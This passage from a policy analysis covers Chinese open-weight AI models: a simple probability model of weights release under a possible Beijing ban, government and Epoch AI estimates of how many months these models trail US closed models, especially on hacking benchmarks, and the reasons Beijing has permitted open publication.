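Most importantly, the Chinese developers also answer to one government. Companies must register public AI products with the Cyberspace Administration of China and pass a security assessment before deploying them. Remler adds that the rules give authorities access to training data and model weights. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing, and infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

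An order would be easy to carry out because of how companies release their models. Moonshot offered K3 through its own services for 11 days before it published the weights, and K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for two extra weeks of safety tests because of its hacking ability. Such delays let officials see what a model does while the company still controls it.

A simple calculation shows how much a common government changes the odds. Suppose an American company develops a model with some dangerous ability and keeps it closed. Let p be the chance that a given Chinese developer publishes weights with the same ability within a certain time, and let n be the number of developers. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one release is therefore:

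1 − (1 − p)^n

If five developers decide independently and each has a 50% chance of releasing its weights, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.5^5 = 0.969, or about 97%. This is why the number of Chinese developers seems so discouraging to anyone who wants a US limit on publishing weights.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that Beijing forbids all of them to publish such a model, and that they obey. A release can happen only in the other 70% of cases, so its probability falls to 0.7 × 0.969, or about 68%. These numbers are made up to show the structure of the problem and are not estimates, but the structure is informative:

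| Independent developers | At least one release, with no ban possible | At least one release, with a 30% chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 3 | 88% | 61% |
| 5 | 97% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 70% |

If a ban were impossible, adding developers would bring the probability arbitrarily close to 100%, but the possibility of a ban caps it at 70%. Under that cap, going from five developers to ten adds only two percentage points. Forecasters of the supply of Chinese weights should therefore spend less effort counting companies and more estimating what Beijing will do.

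By the same rough method, if Alibaba's investment made two of the five companies always act alike, there would in effect be four independent decisions, and the chance of at least one release if there were no ban would fall only from 97% to 94%. A shared shortage of chips or of American models' outputs could matter more. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of matching the dangerous ability and publishing it in good conditions, a 20% chance in bad conditions, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each company's average chance is still 50%, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 84%, or 59% after including the 30% chance of a ban.

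The model is crude. A real ban might cover only some AI systems, or companies might evade it. The value of p will probably also be lower for an ability that developers find alarming, as Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data suggests. A ban would come too late for weights already published, such as K3's, which neither Beijing nor Moonshot can recall.

An order from Beijing binds only Chinese developers. In December 2025, the French company Mistral was the only developer from outside China and the United States with a model among the 25 highest-ranked open models. If Mistral or another developer outside Beijing's control had a one-in-five chance of releasing a model with the same dangerous ability, the chance of at least one release would rise from 68% to 74%, which is higher than any number of additional Chinese companies could raise it.

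## How far Chinese open-weight models trail the US frontier

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American closed ones. Some developers' own tests suggest two months or less, and on one widely used index Kimi K3.1 Pro had nearly caught up by October. Much of the disagreement arises because the gap varies by ability. For example, Chinese models are about level with American ones in competition mathematics but well behind at breaking into a computer network over many steps.

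### Computing the lag

The basic calculation is simple:

1. Choose a test and a score on it.
2. Find the first closed model to reach that score and note its release date.
3. Find the first open-weight model to reach it and note when its weights came out.
4. Subtract the first date from the second.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 was released on 5 February 2026 and GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

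GLM-5.2's lag differs on other tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also rated it level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, but with the older GPT-5.2 in overall ability. When UK AISI had GLM-5.2 attack a whole simulated network, the model got only as far as Opus 4.5 did. Z.ai itself placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

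| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Comparable closed model | Closed model's release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, coding | Claude Opus 4.7 or better | 16 April 2026 | 2.0 months at most |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| UK AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

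All four figures describe the same weights, so a lag in months means little unless the test is named.

### DeepSeek and Kimi models, September 2025 to May 2026

In its first evaluation of Chinese models, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models, including R1 and the newer V3.1, and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of them, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI did not estimate how many months V3.1 trailed the American models.

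CAISI found DeepSeek far behind in only some subjects, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed it "trailing far behind". On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0% and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

A month later Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

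Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published an evaluation of it on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On CAISI's software benchmark and both of its hacking benchmarks, though, it scored below Claude Opus 4, which had come out five and a half months earlier, so its lag on those tasks was longer than that.

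UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, also from December, cited outside data that put open models four to eight months behind and concluded that the gap had narrowed over two years.

CAISI's first published lag in months was for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine them, it used a method from educational testing called item response theory. The models are treated like students and the tasks like exam questions. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

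p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving the five subjects equal weight. It then puts the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

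In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results had suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were not public. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

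At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day in that period, it found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open-weight model available that day. It then averaged the time between each day and that earlier date.

The phrase "not significantly better" makes this rule lenient. Because ECI scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

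Kimi K2.6 shows why the stricter figure is longer. It came out on 20 April 2026 with an ECI of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released on 18 November 2025. By its main score, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release and more than six months behind by 28 May, because the lag grows every day the open model stays the same. A lag measured on release day is therefore shorter than an average over time.

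The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, which Epoch AI likened to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. A four-month lag therefore looks more like the low end of a range than a central estimate, and Epoch AI warns that its method may understate the gap.

### Hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, suggested that open models might be five to seven months behind in hacking (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). A more detailed UK AISI study in July tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the two most likely candidates for the most capable open-weight hacking model, in two ways.

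The first part used the 70 short tasks, which covered skills such as finding flaws in software and working out how a program operates. They ranged from problems a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that needed ten years' experience, though only eight were in the hardest group. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 was four months behind at every level of difficulty, and V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

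In the second, broader part, UK AISI used simulated networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which put it just under seven months behind. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and had not been a frontier hacking model even when new.

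UK AISI treated the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test models on. A model may stop partway through an attack because it lacks a skill the next step requires or because it is bad at sticking to a long plan, and it is hard to tell which. Both problems would matter outside hacking too, since much valuable work consists of long tasks. The lag of four to seven months was clearly shorter than the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025.

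Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. One week later, and four days before the weights came out, the two governments published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave scores but no lag in months:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
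| ExploitBench, tasks completed to the most serious stage | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| "The Last Ones", average step reached | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack. K3 also completed the whole simulated network once in ten attempts, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

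These results put a rough lower bound of nearly three months on K3's lag. In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5, which came out on 23 April, at 40.7% on ExploitBench, and K3 scored lower. The comparison is imperfect, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24% in the joint one, but that difference is small compared with the gap between K3 and GPT-5.5. The joint assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from ExploitBench alone.

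### GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, it reported some scores above those of the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes CyberGym as a test of finding known security flaws. But GLM-5.3 trailed Mythos 5 on two other tests, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in a timed test of building attacks GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

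Outside testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was a large step forward for open weights. On 17 September, CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The security company Irregular found that it could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leaders (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

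Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Epoch AI used GLM-5.3's hacking scores to estimate a lag of six to seven months. It is slightly unclear what date the lag is counted back from. If it is the weights' release on 28 August, the comparable closed models date from January or February. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, make the comparison with the best closed models of "6-7 months ago", which points to March or April. In that case, the lag on release day was closer to five months.

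Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched on 23 October, came closest to the frontier in general ability. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index that month, three points behind the leader and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Willison noted. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it also passed the latest open models from DeepSeek (V4.1-Flash) and the phone maker Xiaomi (MiMo-V2.6-Pro).

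On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. 凤凰网's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026) points out that Artificial Analysis got 67% for K3.1 Pro when it ran the test itself, so Moonshot had not inflated its own score. In a comparison on realistic office work, K3.1 Pro came third, 20 points behind Opus 5.5, which scored 1,866.

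EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives a lag of 93 days, based on a new measure called Progress Index v1. The same article, dated 4 December, puts K3.1 Pro at 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, down from 55 in October and 11 or 12 points behind the leaders. New American models could have widened the gap, but they could not have lowered K3.1 Pro's own score, so the scale or the test settings probably changed. The October result now looks less secure, and the 93-day figure needs support from a better-documented source.

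EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo, a new American open-weight model, matched Anthropic's Fable 5 after 177 days. If that figure is right, Ergo trailed the closed frontier by about as much as Chinese open models usually do.

### Why the estimates disagree

The measured gap depends most on the choice of benchmark. GLM-5.3 did not trail Mythos 5 on CyberGym but was far behind it on ExploitBench. Mathematics tests that nearly every good model passes are even less informative. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first offered to selected organisations in April 2026, scored 99.5%. On PortBench, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%, respectively. Including many nearly solved tests in an average makes the models look closer than they are on difficult work.

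*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fixed set of tests also becomes less useful as models improve. People write benchmarks to be hard for the models of their time, so an old benchmark can no longer separate today's models, and a new one may give every older model a score near zero. Any long-running estimate has to combine different tests, as Epoch AI and CAISI both do, and the result depends partly on the method.

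Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on the nine public ones but 8–10 months behind on the eight private ones. The private tests may have covered harder subjects, so tuning need not explain all of the difference. The larger gap on private tests fits CAISI's experience with V4 Pro. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described Kimi K3's benchmark scores as exceptionally strong but thought the model showed signs of "benchmaxxing", meaning that Moonshot may have improved the scores at the expense of more general ability. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but the joint assessment a few days later did find a large gap in hacking.

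Distillation could produce a similar pattern, because a model that learns from another's answers will do best on the kinds of question it has seen answered. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor results on the hardest hacking tasks. American companies block many hacking requests, so someone collecting their models' answers would get few good examples of complete attacks. This explanation is plausible, but the results do not show that Moonshot distilled K3 from Fable, because a model trained entirely on a company's own data, with little material on hacking, would perform much the same.

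Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so a low hacking score would be a poor measure of the company's general progress.

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while CAISI got 25.4%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the instructions it gives the model, the software the model works through and the limit on how much text the model may produce. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse without a special prompt that Z.ai supplied. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

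UK AISI gave each model the same number of tokens for a network attack, not the same amount of money. At the developers' prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so one Opus attempt cost as much as about 71 with V4 Pro. Repeated attempts help with tasks a model can sometimes do, though probably not with an attack in which it always gets stuck at the same point. A test with a fixed budget in dollars would therefore show a somewhat shorter lag.

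Open models are not always cheaper for the same result. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. V4 Pro, though, was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Opus 5.5, but it uses a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model used 150 million tokens to run its index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models.

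The lag also depends on the hardware available. The models with the shortest lags need a rack of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate that frontier performance takes up to a year to reach models that run on one good graphics card.

Nearly all these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but American companies may have better ones that they have not released. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Measuring from the announcement instead of the release would add nearly four months to the lag of any open model that matched it. Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

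Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but they usually release them after a short delay. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than that, the actual lag between the two countries' best models is longer than the published figures, perhaps by several months, though nobody outside the companies can measure it well.

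### Has the lag changed?

The best evidence comes from evaluators who measured the lag more than once with similar methods:

| Evaluator and subject | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 3 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| CAISI, general ability | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026) | About 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
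| UK AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (V4 Pro and GLM-5.2) |

Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rose slightly, and the other two fell. A different test or an unusually good release could shift the estimated gap in general ability by a month or two. On CAISI's private software test, for instance, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro, although its overall score was higher. The fall in UK AISI's estimate is larger and probably reflects a real narrowing of the gap.

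*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. American companies had just begun training reasoning models, and DeepSeek copied the idea quickly. The gap has grown since then, although it has shrunk since mid-2025, at least for hacking.

The general lag has probably held at roughly half a year since 2025, while the lag in hacking has probably narrowed to about the same length. K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the lag further in coding and office work, but one model's result on one index is not enough to establish this. In September 2026, Epoch AI still found a lag of about seven months in furniture assembly, a test of reasoning about photographs.

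UK AISI warned in July that its results did not show whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Soon afterward, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, so the scores may not be comparable. If they are, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview's jump on this test in under five months. GLM-5.3 still trailed the newer Mythos 5 by a wide margin.

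The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same, because six months cover more progress when the frontier moves faster. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap grew from about 7 points to 8, although the uncertainty range for the second figure is 7 to 11. Chinese companies could also slow down over the next few months. EconoTimes reported in late November that new American limits on computing power might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until 2027 and lengthen the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or longer.

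### The complaint about slow testing

Chinese models trail the US frontier by about half a year, so an evaluation that takes several months to appear will often describe a model that has already been overtaken. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, calls US government testing of Chinese models "slow and sporadic". The official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them.

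This is one person's account, though the public record is consistent with it. CAISI did not publish an evaluation of R1 until 30 September 2025, more than eight months after its release. By then DeepSeek had released V3.1 and an updated R1, and Congress and the White House had spent most of the year debating R1 without the government's own results.

CAISI has since become much faster. It published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release, that of GLM-5.2 after 22 days, and that of GLM-5.3 20 days after the weights came out. The joint assessment of K3 came a week after the model's launch. It was also the first standalone assessment of a Chinese model by UK AISI, which had been operating since 2023.

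Government testing of these models remains patchy. Just Security counted five CAISI reports on Chinese open-weight models by August 2026, apparently all on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba had no separate report, despite the popularity of its Qwen models. The article's author estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. Quick assessments are also limited. UK AISI and CAISI assessed K3 in a week only by running a small set of tests, and they could not say how many months behind it was.

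## Why Beijing allowed open release up to mid-2026

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days later. The Chinese government could have stopped this release and the ones before it, but it had little reason to. Open models brought China users and goodwill abroad and required almost nothing from the state, and the companies wanted to publish them anyway. Chinese regulators worried mainly about politically unacceptable text, which they could control by supervising chatbots and apps inside China. They did not routinely test models for the hacking and biological abilities that concern people in Washington.

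### The official line from 2017 to 2026

Chinese officials praised open source well before anyone worried about model weights. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The translation in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) lists "Open-Source and Open" among four basic principles. The drafters wanted companies, universities and the armed forces to share research, and they wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". They admitted that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips. Webster notes that the Google paper behind today's language models had only just appeared, so the drafters can't have had downloadable chatbots in mind.

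Later documents kept both ideas. China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally, according to AGORA's translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The rules do not mention open-source models.

Open source then became part of Chinese diplomacy. The foreign ministry promoted it in a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. A longer action plan followed on 26 July 2025. In translation, Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an international public good. Meinhardt and colleagues read the plan's support for open-source AI as an implicit contrast with US export controls and closed models. In a speech the same day, Premier Li Qiang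 both called for open-source development and warned about security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. At home, the government's 2025 "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI across industries, encouraged academic institutions to count open-source contributions alongside publications when judging researchers.

Officials knew openness had risks. China's official safety frameworks list dangers from open-source models, and by December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues saw policymakers growing more concerned about misuse.

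The official English text of Xi's Shanghai speech, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), mentions open source once, in a passage on economic development. In the next passage, Xi calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "secure and controllable". He also objects to stretching the idea of national security in AI, presumably with US export controls in mind, and ends by asking for better measures to "forestall loss of control". He does not mention model weights or say what would make a model too dangerous to publish.

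Specialists disagreed about how much the praise for open source meant. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, called the speech the culmination of a policy that had developed since the US sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. But Loke's idea of openness includes sharing know-how and infrastructure, and Loke considers it almost irrelevant whether future Chinese models have open weights. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, concluded that China was not yet ready to abandon open source but would probably test models more before release and set stricter rules on what companies could publish.

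Others considered whom Xi was addressing. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a podcast discussion recorded that week, Jordan Schneider compared the speech with Xi's 2017 defence of open trade at Davos, which China followed within weeks with economic coercion against South Korea. Lily Ottinger thought Xi might be reassuring Chinese researchers who remembered the government's crackdown on technology companies, which began in 2020. Aqib Zakaria suspected Xi was instead warning companies tempted to close their models not to do so.

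Webster's interpretation, that the government had embraced open models without deciding how to balance them against security, fits the documents best. Officials had been asking for both openness and control since 2017, when there were no powerful open models to restrict, so their repeating it in 2026 is weak evidence of where they would draw the line. Irene Zhang also pointed out on ChinaTalk that a speech like this sets a general direction and is not an instruction to regulators.

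Xi's mention of losing control was newer. Chinese officials had long used "controllable" to mean, among other things, political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the research institute MERICS. But she knew of no earlier time Xi had mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group said safety usually came near the end of leaders' speeches and linked its new prominence to Chinese models approaching the frontier. But Arcesati found it unclear whether Chinese leaders shared the international safety community's fear that an AI system might pursue goals its makers did not intend.

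### What the government gains

The most visible benefit is worldwide use. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. By July 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which connects customers to many models, were Chinese open-weight ones, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to see China more favourably, and Qwen's users may buy Chinese cloud services.

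The Chinese government uses these models too. According to a March 2025 report, at least 72 local governments had already built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

Open models also support China's claim to be helping countries that the United States leaves out. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its reported members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, but no major Western democracy. In a speech the next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and said China would enable 30 countries to use its AI weather-warning system. Schaefer thought this offer was more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, because many governments cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not help write.

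How much influence China will gain from open release is uncertain. Schaefer described the popularity of Chinese open models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But downloaded weights keep working whatever Beijing does, so any dependence comes mostly from services sold with the model. Huawei, for instance, offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud business in sub-Saharan Africa, including South Africa. Price is another limit. Irene Zhang noted that K3 cost more than earlier Chinese open models, which matters most in the poorer countries that China is trying to win over.

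Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster thinks Chinese leaders may welcome this as a way to hit back at the US for restricting their access to chips. The gain for China as a whole is less obvious. Schneider estimated that there was about ten times as much computing power outside China as inside it. If Chinese companies give away good models, businesses elsewhere can run many more copies than Chinese businesses can. This hurts American companies that sell access to models but gives other American companies cheaper AI.

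Publishing weights lets Chinese developers who are short of chips spread a model further than their own hardware could, as Moonshot found with K3. It also helps them reach paying customers overseas. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, who attended the Shanghai conference, reported that Chinese customers spend little on text models and that a growing share of the developers' revenue comes from abroad. Beijing therefore has a reason to allow publication if it wants these companies to survive without enormous subsidies.

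### State support and the developers' own reasons

None of this shows that the government told companies to publish their weights. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, said in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that open source "was never a national strategy dictated from the top". Meinhardt and colleagues give the state more credit. They describe its support as long-standing, top-down and substantial, though not the only reason for the models' success.

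The two accounts can be reconciled because the government was encouraging something that DeepSeek was already doing. Meinhardt and colleagues found that the state had mostly helped indirectly, for example by training engineers, funding public research and building computing infrastructure, and had rarely subsidised developers of open models directly. Some local governments have started funding projects that work with open-source communities. DeepSeek appears to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Premier Li invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a high-level meeting only after the release of V3 had attracted attention.

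The relationship has become closer since then. By July 2026 DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan from investors including state funds. Graylin describes it as a partly state-owned national champion whose investors expect the government to support it. Irene Zhang interpreted the same funding round differently, because Liang had put in 20 billion yuan of his own money to keep control and could have taken much more from the state. Official attention has also reportedly brought travel restrictions for some DeepSeek executives.

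Companies had their own commercial reasons to publish. They hoped that users of a free model would pay for other services, and start-ups saw from DeepSeek's fame after R1 that an open release could attract investors and staff. Developers who met Graylin in Shanghai said that the government had not pressed them to close their models, and that Alibaba had kept some of its models closed for business reasons. Alibaba's ability to do this is good evidence that openness was not compulsory.

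Many researchers also believe in openness for its own sake. Ottinger, who had visited Chinese AI companies, said researchers had learned a lot from open-source software and felt strongly about giving back. Some told her, "this is in our blood." Publishing good work also earns them respect from researchers abroad. In July 2026 the head of MiniMax pledged 1% of the company's market value to supporting open source, and a leaked memo by Z.ai's founder described open source as part of the company's mission.

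Conviction and self-interest are hard to tell apart while both favour publishing weights. Alibaba's behaviour suggests that companies usually follow their commercial interests when the two conflict, at least if they are large and have their own cloud business. Researchers' beliefs may matter more at a start-up such as Moonshot, where Irene Zhang saw relatively little interest in commercial products. Xu noted that a growing number of Chinese developers were keeping models closed for commercial reasons.

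### What officials check before release

The 2023 rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship.

A pseudonymous researcher, Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 to find out how this works. The procedure varied and kept changing, but it usually went roughly like this:

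1. The company registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the company also registers the model itself. It submits documents that include a report on its own safety tests, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. The company gives provincial officials accounts so that they, or an outside agency, can question the model before launch.
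4. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, for as many rounds as necessary.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many companies now only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that officials had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan's view for 2024, since a company could not formally fail but might be stuck in testing for a long time. Sheehan said on ChinaTalk that the process had delayed some releases by three to six months in 2023 but had since become more like registration, though it still took companies a lot of work. The number of registered services rose from 190 in August 2024 to 796 by the end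 of February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* (2026).

Officials mainly check content. The rules require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbid text that incites subversion, separatism or terrorism, among many other things. A technical standard from February 2024, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, includes guidance on answering questions about Chinese history and the political system. Developers must also filter illegal material out of their training data at several stages, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

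These rules were not designed for the publication of weights. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering a service to the mainland public, so read literally, they do not cover a company that only posts weights for foreigners to download. The exemption makes little difference to Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all run public services in China. But Sheehan said companies do not register every new version, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba have registered far fewer models than they have posted online. The rules also do not stop a foreign user from removing a model's political restrictions for use abroad.

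Sheehan said that companies had to let the CAC test their models but, at least historically, had not been required to hand over the weights. This seems to conflict with Remler's statement that Chinese rules give the authorities access to weights. The 2023 rules require companies to explain their models and provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports" during inspections. Officials could probably use that clause to demand weights even if they do not normally ask for them.

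### The missing tests for hacking and biology

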